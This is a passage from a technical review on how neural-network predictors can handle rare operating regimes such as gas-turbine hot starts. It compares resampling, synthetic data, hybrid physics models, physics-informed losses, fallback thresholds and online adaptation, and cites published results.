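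### Resampling in practice

The 2025 survey by Avelino and colleagues offers the broadest comparison of resampling methods. They tested six methods, plus no resampling, with six kinds of model on 30 data sets. The data sets had 60 to 20,640 rows, of which 5% to 23% had rare output values. The table shows the number of data sets on which each option gave the small neural network its best result, by two scores that emphasise rare outputs.

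| Option | Best by F1 score | Best by relevance-weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No resampling | 3 | 2 |
| Plain oversampling | 12 | 9 |
| SMOGN | 6 | 7 |
| SmoteR | 4 | 4 |
| Added noise | 3 | 4 |
| WERCS | 1 | 3 |
| Undersampling | 1 | 1 |

Copying existing rows worked best for the neural network, and undersampling had a worse average rank than leaving the data unchanged. Across all six kinds of model, copying, adding noise and WERCS generally did best, while SmoteR, SMOGN and undersampling did worst. Interpolation therefore had no general advantage over copying rows.

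The case for resampling is a little weaker than it looks from the counts, because seven equally good options would each win about four of the 30 data sets, and two or three wins for no resampling is not far below that. The best choice also varied with the data set, the model and the score. Small data sets with few rare cases were the hardest for every method. All the methods defined rarity by output value, so the survey provides no direct evidence about rare regimes with ordinary outputs.

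The virtual-sensor tests of Puetz and colleagues gave similarly mixed results.

### Generated examples

Newer methods train a second network to generate rare examples. *More Data or Better Algorithms* (Alahyari, 2025) presents LatentDiff, which generates a network's internal features instead of raw inputs. It first trains an ordinary predictor and records the features its earlier layers compute. It then trains a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic data, to produce features for a given output value. LatentDiff generates more features for output values that are scarce or badly predicted, discards features that lie too far from the real ones, and uses the rest to help train the predictor's final layer.

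Alahyari tested the method on estimating age from photographs, rating how similar two sentences are, and predicting house prices. The table compares it with other methods on the sentence task and on one of the two photograph collections. Errors are average errors in years for age and mean squared errors for similarity.

| Method | Age, common values | Age, rare values | Similarity, common values | Similarity, rare values |
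|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.44 | 18.21 | 0.920 | 1.039 |
| Inverse-square-root weighting | 7.39 | 14.03 | 0.939 | 1.102 |
| LDS | 7.20 | 15.64 | 0.921 | 1.004 |
| Balanced MSE (one version) | 8.35 | 15.15 | not given | not given |
| LatentDiff | 7.24 | 9.83 | 0.817 | 0.948 |

LatentDiff nearly halved the error on rare ages without increasing it on common ones. Its gains on sentence similarity were smaller, and the error on moderately common values rose from 0.938 to 1.127. Weighting improved predictions for rare ages but worsened them for rare similarity scores. Balanced MSE reduced the error on rare ages but increased it on common ones, and another version of it did slightly worse than ordinary training on rare ages too.

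The age result depends on a large collection of photographs, in which faces of neighbouring ages share many features. A generator can learn from these photographs how ageing changes a face and apply that to ages with few examples. Two hot starts provide far less data, and cold starts would help only if they also showed how hot metal changes the turbine's behaviour.

Alahyari, Mehdipour Ghobadlou and Domaratzki (2025), in *Regression Augmentation With Data-Driven Segmentation*, look for rare combinations of inputs and output instead of rare outputs alone. This could in principle pick out the first second of a hot start, when 565 K is unusual for the fuel flow. Their method trains a generator on the rare rows and keeps the synthetic row closest to each real one. On 32 tables of 186 to 22,784 rows, they report consistently better results than with copying, SMOGN and a related interpolation method.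 But if metal temperature is not an input, synthetic hot starts would only raise the prediction for cold starts, as giving the real hot starts more weight would. They also split the rows into training and test sets at random. With machine recordings, this would put windows from the same run in both sets.

Synthetic examples can also fall where no real example would. *DADIR* (Shahbazi, Mohammadi and Afsharchi, 2026) aims to prevent this by grouping examples with similar inputs before generating new ones within sparse groups. It reports better predictions overall, especially for rare outputs. *Hybrid Imbalanced Regression Through Unified Data-Level and Algorithm-Level Balancing* (Shahbazi, Mohammadi and Afsharchi, 2026) combines synthetic examples with a weighted loss and reports improvements over either approach alone on 16 data sets.

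To test any of these generators on a rare regime, engineers have to withhold a complete real run from both the generator and the predictor. If the data contain only two hot starts, the generator has to train on the other one and can produce only variations on it.

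## Missing inputs, physical models and fallback rules

Reweighting and synthetic examples do not change the network's inputs or structure, so they are not enough when two regimes look identical in the recorded inputs. The easiest remedy is then usually to add the variable that distinguishes them.

### Adding the missing variable

For the turbine, a thermocouple in the casing would measure the metal temperature directly. Time since shutdown costs almost nothing, because the control system already logs when each run ended. Engineers can also estimate the metal temperature from the operating history. The simplest estimate treats the metal as a single lump whose temperature $T_m$ moves towards the temperature $T_g$ of the gas around it:

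$$\frac{dT_m}{dt}=\frac{T_g-T_m}{\tau}.$$

After a shutdown, the metal's excess temperature decays as $e^{-t/\tau}$. With the 60 K effect and ten-hour time constant assumed earlier, hot metal adds 36 K to the outlet temperature after five hours and 8 K after 20 hours. A network that receives the time since shutdown has to learn this curve from starts at several different times after shutdown. If it receives the estimated metal temperature instead, the relation to outlet temperature is nearly linear, and two or three hot starts may be enough. The estimate also accounts for a turbine that ran for only a few minutes and never became hot.

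An added input helps only if the training runs contain enough different values of it. Bourchas and Papalambrou (2026), in *Scientific Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning for Vessel Power Prediction*, list the time since the last dry-docking among the inputs to a model of a ship's engine power, because hulls become fouled between cleanings. Their five months of data can't show how power changes over several years of fouling.

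In *A novel approach for quality control of automated production lines* (2023), Bono, Radicioni and Cinquemani trained a network to detect misalignment in a metal-stamping machine from its vibration. The production rate was one of the inputs, but the training data came from only two rates, 400 and 800 parts per minute. Accuracy was 99.8% at those rates but only about 57% at the intermediate rates of 500 and 600.

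Bono and colleagues then removed the network's last layer and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the features it computed for correctly aligned cycles at all four rates. They classified cycles far from this distribution as faulty. At a new rate, this method needs only correctly aligned cycles, which are easy to record just after maintenance. They report an accuracy above 92% at the new rates. But about 95% of the cycles at those rates in the test set they describe were misaligned, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have scored slightly higher.

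### A separate model for each regime

If engineers know which regime a run belongs to, they can train one model per regime and switch between them, as Bahlawan and colleagues did for cold, warm and hot starts. Each model then avoids averaging over the other regimes, but it has fewer runs to learn from.

Suppose 18 cold and two hot starts have the same inputs, and starts of each kind vary with a standard deviation of 15 °C. A model that predicts the average of the two hot starts has an expected error of 18 °C on a new hot start. A single model that predicts the average of all 20 has an expected error of 56 °C on that start if the regime averages differ by 60 °C, but only 16 °C if they differ by 5 °C. The hot-start model is better once the difference exceeds about 11 °C.

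A separate hot-start network also has to relearn from two runs what hot and cold starts have in common, such as how shaft speed responds to fuel. A single network with the start type as an extra input avoids this. Engineers can also train most of the network on all the runs and fit only a small final part for each regime.

Switching between models can add errors at the boundary between regimes. If one model covers restarts within four hours of shutdown and another covers four to 11 hours, and neither receives the exact time, the first would add about 49 K for hot metal and the second about 29 K. The true effect at four hours is 40 K, so both predictions would be wrong by about 10 K near the boundary, and they would differ by 20 K for restarts only a few minutes apart. Blending the two models near the boundary removes the jump.

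### Adding a network to a physical model

A hybrid model uses known physics for part of the prediction and a network for the rest. In the most common form,

$$\hat y(x)=p(x)+g(x),$$

where $p$ is a physical model and $g$ is a learned correction. Engineers first run the physical model on the inputs of every training run. They subtract its output from the measurements, train the network on the differences, and add the network's output to the physical prediction in use. The network no longer has to learn the main trend, so it may need fewer runs.

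Bourchas and Papalambrou built their ship model this way. The physical part, derived from sea trials, was $P=cV^n$, where $P$ is engine power, $V$ is speed through the water, and $c$ and $n$ are constants fitted for that ship. They compared three learning methods with and without this part, on about 40,000 measurements divided at random. The hybrid versions had average test errors 19% to 35% higher, an increase that Bourchas and Papalambrou consider small. Part of the increase for the plain neural network may be due to size, since its hybrid version used a much smaller network.

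The paper's case for the hybrid rests on plotted curves at speeds with little or no data. There, the plain models' power curves flattened or bent implausibly, while the hybrid curves rose smoothly, as the propeller law predicts. The paper gives no error figures for those speeds, so the plots show that the hybrid is more plausible there, but not that it is more accurate.

A network can also supply one missing process inside a physical model. *Application of Neural Networks and Transfer Learning to Turbomachinery Heat Transfer* (Baumann, Koch and Staudacher, 2022) uses one to model the heat flow between the gas and the metal of a small turboshaft engine. In one acceleration, the compressor reached a steady speed within 18 seconds, but its exit temperature kept rising for nearly two minutes more as the metal warmed. An engine model that ignores heat transfer cannot reproduce this slow rise.

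Baumann and colleagues began with a detailed model of heat flow in a simple pipe. They simulated 4,096 responses to a sudden temperature change and used 60% of the data to train a network. The inputs were dimensionless, meaning that their units cancel. One was the Fourier number,

$$\mathrm{Fo}=\frac{k\,t}{\rho c\,\delta^2},$$

where $k$ is the metal's thermal conductivity, $\rho c$ its heat capacity per unit volume, $\delta$ its thickness and $t$ the time since the change. A wall twice as thick takes four times as long to reach the same Fourier number, so a single learned curve can serve thick and thin parts. The other inputs compare heat transfer at the surfaces with conduction through the metal, and describe the engine's operating point.

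They then adapted the network to the real engine with 16 recorded manoeuvres and kept four for testing. They first trained only one added layer, then gently adjusted the whole network. Finally, they placed the network inside a standard engine performance model, which adds up the heat flows caused by successive temperature changes.

The model followed the measured temperatures much better with heat transfer than without it. Baumann and colleagues plot this for two manoeuvres, after shifting each prediction to match the final measured temperature, so the evidence concerns the shape of the transient. They did not withhold a rare regime from training. For larger engines, they recommend adapting the network with hot re-slams, in which the heat flows are large.

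### Limiting the correction to familiar conditions

Engineers often expect a hybrid model to return to its physical prediction in unfamiliar conditions. An ordinary network does not guarantee this, because its correction can level off at a large value or continue in a straight line. One way to enforce the return is to multiply the correction by a gate $\eta$:

$$\hat y(x)=p(x)+\eta(x)\,g(x).$$

The gate is 1 near the training data and falls to 0 far away. For example, $\eta=e^{-(d/\ell)^2}$ uses the distance $d$ to the nearest training run and a chosen length $\ell$. Suppose the physical model predicts 520 °C and the network's correction is −30 °C. The combined prediction is 490 °C at zero distance, 509 °C at a distance of $\ell$ and 519 °C at $2\ell$. If a Gaussian process with a mean of zero and a standard distance-based kernel supplies the correction instead, the correction falls to zero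 far from the data without a gate.

*Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection* (Sanford, Clark and colleagues, 2022) tested gates in a coarse climate model. A neural network corrected the model's temperature, humidity and wind in each vertical column of air. The table compares the coarse model's year-long simulations with a more detailed simulation.

| Version | Temperature error | Rainfall error | Columns left uncorrected |
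|---|---|---|---|
| Physical model only | 2.09 K | 1.78 mm/day | 100% |
| Correction, no gate | 2.43 K (crashed after 38 days) | 3.39 mm/day | 0% |
| Gate based on minimum and maximum | 5.15 K | 3.57 mm/day | 36% |
| Gate based on similarity to training data | 1.53 K | 1.24 mm/day | 51% |

The minimum–maximum gate prevented the crash but gave the worst temperatures, because it let through unfamiliar combinations of ordinary values. The similarity gate outperformed the physical model even though it switched off about half of the corrections. Sanford and colleagues tried many gate settings, so the best result may slightly overstate the gate's performance. In the stellar-collapse simulation described earlier, a gate that returned most cells to the solver eliminated the time savings. Here the fallback required no extra computation because the coarse physical model was already running.

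When a gate removes the correction, the prediction is only as good as the physical model. If that model ignores heat stored in the metal, removing the correction for an unfamiliar hot start brings back the full 60 K error. Engineers should therefore test the physical model by itself on whatever rare runs they have.

### Hybrid models on withheld conditions

The most thorough recent test of a hybrid model on a withheld regime concerns floods. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2025) compares an LSTM, a simple physical model that treats each basin as connected water stores, and a hybrid in which an LSTM chooses the physical model's parameters. The study used 34 years of data from 531 river basins in the United States, training only on years in which a basin's flow stayed below the level it exceeds about once in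 five years and testing on years with larger floods.

Over the whole test period, the median score was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for the physical model, on a measure with the same formula as $R^2$. For floods rarer than once in 25 years, the difference in error between the LSTM and the hybrid was smaller than the variation between random initialisations. For floods rarer than once in 100 years, all three models had typical errors close to 60%.

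The hybrid had an advantage on the very largest flows because its physical stores have no output ceiling. The LSTM's weights limited its output to 83.9 mm of water per day, and some floods in the Pacific Northwest exceeded this. In dry basins, however, the LSTM did better, probably because the physical model has no direct path for rain that runs straight off the surface.

Experiments on machines are smaller but gave similar results. Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control*, recorded 15 runs of a heated miniature greenhouse and modeled its temperature with an LSTM, a linear model, a purely physical model and a hybrid. When they removed temperatures above 29.7 °C from the training data, errors rose for every model except the physical one, which ignores heat loss through the walls and was equally poor in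 both conditions. The hybrid still beat the LSTM in some cases. The test was mild because two of the three test profiles exceeded the training range by less than 1 °C.

A hybrid model can be the best one available for a new operating regime and still be too inaccurate to use there. *Machine learning-based hybrid dynamic modeling and economic predictive control of carbon capture* (2025) trained a hybrid model of a ship's carbon-capture plant on one operating condition and tested it on two others. The hybrid had lower errors than a plain network in all three conditions, with a quarter as many training samples. But its mean squared error rose from 0.0040 in the training condition to 0.0101 and 0.1852 in the new ones. The last figure corresponds to a root-mean-square error almost seven times that in the training condition.

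### Physics in the training loss

A physics-informed neural network has no separate physical model. Engineers instead add a penalty to the training loss for predictions that violate a known equation:

$$L=L_{\text{data}}+\lambda\,\overline{r^2}.$$

Here $r$ is the residual, the amount by which the prediction fails to satisfy the equation, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Calculating $r$ requires no measured output, so engineers can apply the penalty in conditions that no run covers.

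A physics penalty is useful in a rare regime only if the equation holds there. Suppose the equation gives an outlet temperature of 505 K because it omits the heat stored in the metal, but the measured temperature during a hot start is 565 K. With a penalty weight of $\lambda=1$, a flexible network minimises $(f-565)^2+(f-505)^2$ and predicts 535 K. If the training data contain no hot starts, it predicts 505 K for any positive $\lambda$.

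Farazpay and Bora (2026), in *When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models*, measured both effects on simulated equations. They compared the penalty with the best of several general methods for reducing overfitting and tuned each approach equally. For three nonlinear equations, the penalty reduced the error by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5 in the largest networks, even with complete data. It gave no clear benefit for one of the two linear equations and increased the error for the other, presumably because a large network can learn a linear relation from data alone.

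The result reversed on a grid too coarse to resolve the motion. Unresolved small-scale motion affected the true values on that grid, so those values no longer satisfied the equation. For two of the nonlinear equations, the penalty then made the error five to six times larger than with the general methods. Farazpay and Bora note that neither more data nor a larger network removes this bias. Their main tests used new starting conditions for the same equation and so do not measure performance in a withheld regime.

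*Physics-integrated neural differentiable modeling for immersed boundary systems* (2026) tests models trained on flow around a body at two rotation rates on two new rates, one between them and one above them. Errors built up quickly in both the plain network and the network with a physics penalty, and their predictions eventually diverged. A model with the physics built into its structure did best at both new rates, although it too was less accurate at the higher one.

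There is little evidence that physics-informed neural networks can predict rare transients in gas turbines. Sophiya, Bruni and colleagues (2025) review the field in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Industrial Gas Turbines* and say that these networks need less data and improve predictions in unseen operating conditions. However, most of the studies they describe reconstruct the flow around blades, and many report larger errors in highly turbulent flow or where data are sparse. Several needed further constraints for transients. A more encouraging study used a known law of crack growth to predict cracks in turbine nozzles from 13 observations, with a normalised error of 9%.

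One study in the review covers start-up directly. It combines a thermodynamic model of a heavy-duty turbine with a recurrent network for the start, and reports a correlation above 0.98 between predictions and measurements. Correlation ignores constant offsets, so predictions that were 60 K too low throughout a start could still have a correlation of 1 with the measurements.

### Handing over during operation

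A fallback rule covers conditions the predictor cannot handle by switching to a backup when an alarm measure crosses a threshold. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of models that can abstain from predicting, distinguishes two reasons to abstain. Novelty rejection applies when an input is unlike the training data, and ambiguity rejection applies when similar inputs can have different outputs. A hot start whose recorded inputs match those of a cold start would pass a check on distance from the training data, so it calls for a measure of ambiguity, such as the spread between predicted quantiles.

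If the known equations hold, their residual can also serve as an alarm during operation. *Physics-Informed Time-Integrated DeepONet* (2025) tracks the residual at each step and suggests switching to a more accurate method when the residual becomes too large. Like the penalty, this alarm cannot detect an effect that the equations omit.

The threshold depends on costs. Let $p$ be the share of rare starts, $D$ the fraction of them that the alarm detects, and $F$ the fraction of ordinary starts that trigger a false alarm. If a missed rare start costs $M$ and each hand-over costs $H$, the average cost per start is

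$$C=p(1-D)M+\big[pD+(1-p)F\big]H.$$

Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 starts a year, 50 of them rare. Each missed rare start adds 40 units of loss, each hand-over to the fallback adds 1 unit, and the fallback always predicts well enough.

| Rule | Rare starts detected | False alarms | Missed rare starts | Hand-overs | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 0% | 0% | 50 | 0 | 2,000 |
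| High threshold | 60% | 2% | 20 | 49 | 849 |
| Medium threshold | 80% | 10% | 10 | 135 | 535 |
| Low threshold | 96% | 50% | 2 | 523 | 603 |
| Always hand over | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The medium threshold has the lowest cost, although only 40 of its 135 alarms are genuine. If rare starts made up 1% of the total instead of 5%, the high and medium thresholds would cost almost the same, about 186 and 187 units. Only one in 13 medium-threshold alarms would then be genuine, and operators might start to ignore them, which is a reason to prefer the high threshold.

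The detection rate is the least certain number in this calculation. If the alarm detects both of the two available rare runs, the true detection rate could still be as low as 22%, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit. Engineers should check whether the chosen threshold still makes sense at that rate.

The choice of fallback depends on the time available. A simpler model can respond immediately, but a physical solver may need seconds or hours. An operator can judge unusual circumstances but cannot correct a prediction many times a second. In fault detection, the safest response may be to mark the network's output as unreliable and rely on fixed temperature limits until startup is over.

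In closed-loop prediction, the hand-over must also happen early. If the network's outputs have drifted for a minute before the alarm, a solver that starts from the last predicted state starts with that error. The solver should start from recent measurements if there are any. Otherwise, engineers can run a simple physical model alongside the network from the beginning, so that the model's own state is available at the hand-over.

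For steady conditions, engineers can avoid the threshold by letting a solver finish every calculation. *Neural operator-based super-fidelity* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2023) used a network only to supply the starting guess for simulations of airflow and other steady flows. The solver then reached its usual accuracy at least twice as fast. A poor guess in an unfamiliar case mainly adds computing time, provided that the solver still converges. The method saves less time than replacing the solver, and it requires equations that describe the rare regime correctly.

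### Adapting to new conditions

Instead of handing over, engineers can keep training the predictor as new measurements arrive, but it may adapt to a faulty sensor or to the peculiarities of the last few minutes. Lim and colleagues therefore used a validation gate in their reactor-cooling experiment. The current network kept making predictions while candidate replacements trained in the background. A candidate took over only if it lowered the average error on recent data without worsening several other measures, including the largest errors. If the active network's predictions became invalid or hit their physical limits too often, the system returned to the last stable network.

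They tested this on the two held-out transients mentioned earlier. In one, an inserted heat pipe gave the loop a new path for losing heat. The other followed an unfamiliar schedule of power and flow. They repeated each test with three random seeds.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Change from the fixed network |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | 7.06 | – |
| Regular retraining in the background | 6.96 | −1.5% |
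| Fixed rules for when to adapt | 6.54 | −7.3% |
| Retraining plus review by language-model agents at every step | 5.72 | −19.0% |

The 95% interval for the last method's improvement over the fixed network excluded zero, but the intervals of the adaptive methods overlapped, so the study does not establish which of them is best. The evidence for improvement over the fixed network is also weaker than it appears, because the interval treats the six tests as independent although they come from only two transients. Repeating a transient with another seed gives little information about performance on a third. The root-mean-square error also fell by only 6%, which suggests that most of the largest errors remained.

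Adaptation of this kind needs measurements of the predicted quantity soon after each prediction. Lim and colleagues forecast ten seconds ahead, so the true values arrived quickly. A virtual sensor for an unmeasured quantity has no such feedback. Adaptation also starts only after errors have appeared, and Lim and colleagues made updates only after at least two consecutive stretches of serious error, or four of moderate error. A 20-second hot start might be over by then, in which case the update could help only with the next one.

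Training on a new regime can also make the network less accurate on old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, because the loss does not include errors on regimes absent from the new data. Suppose the correct predictions are 20 °C higher in a new regime than in the old one, but the inputs do not distinguish the two. Training only on the new runs then makes predictions for the old regime 20 °C too high. Replay mixes stored examples from old runs into the new training data, but a half-and-half mix would still leave an error of 10 °C in each regime. Replay lets the network fit both regimes if the inputs distinguish them.

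Lim and colleagues used replay and checked for forgetting by running the final networks on all 8,343 original training windows. The average error fell from 2.91 to 1.96, although the error on some individual quantities rose. This is good evidence against wholesale forgetting. But the replay data came from the same windows, so the lower error may partly reflect a closer fit to them. The check also does not show how well the networks would predict a new run of an old regime.

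An average over old windows can also hide the loss of a rare regime. One of the checks after an update used 16 samples drawn from recent and stored data. If hot starts supplied 0.33% of the stored windows, then even if all 16 samples came from stored data, they would include a hot start only about 5% of the time. Engineers should keep at least one complete run from every regime out of the replay data, test each updated network on all of these runs in closed loop, and reject it if the error rises beyond a set limit in any regime. Where a regime has only one run, they have to choose between using it for replay and for this test. Keeping the old network unchanged and adding a separate one for the new regime avoids the choice, but again requires a reliable way to tell which regime the machine is in.
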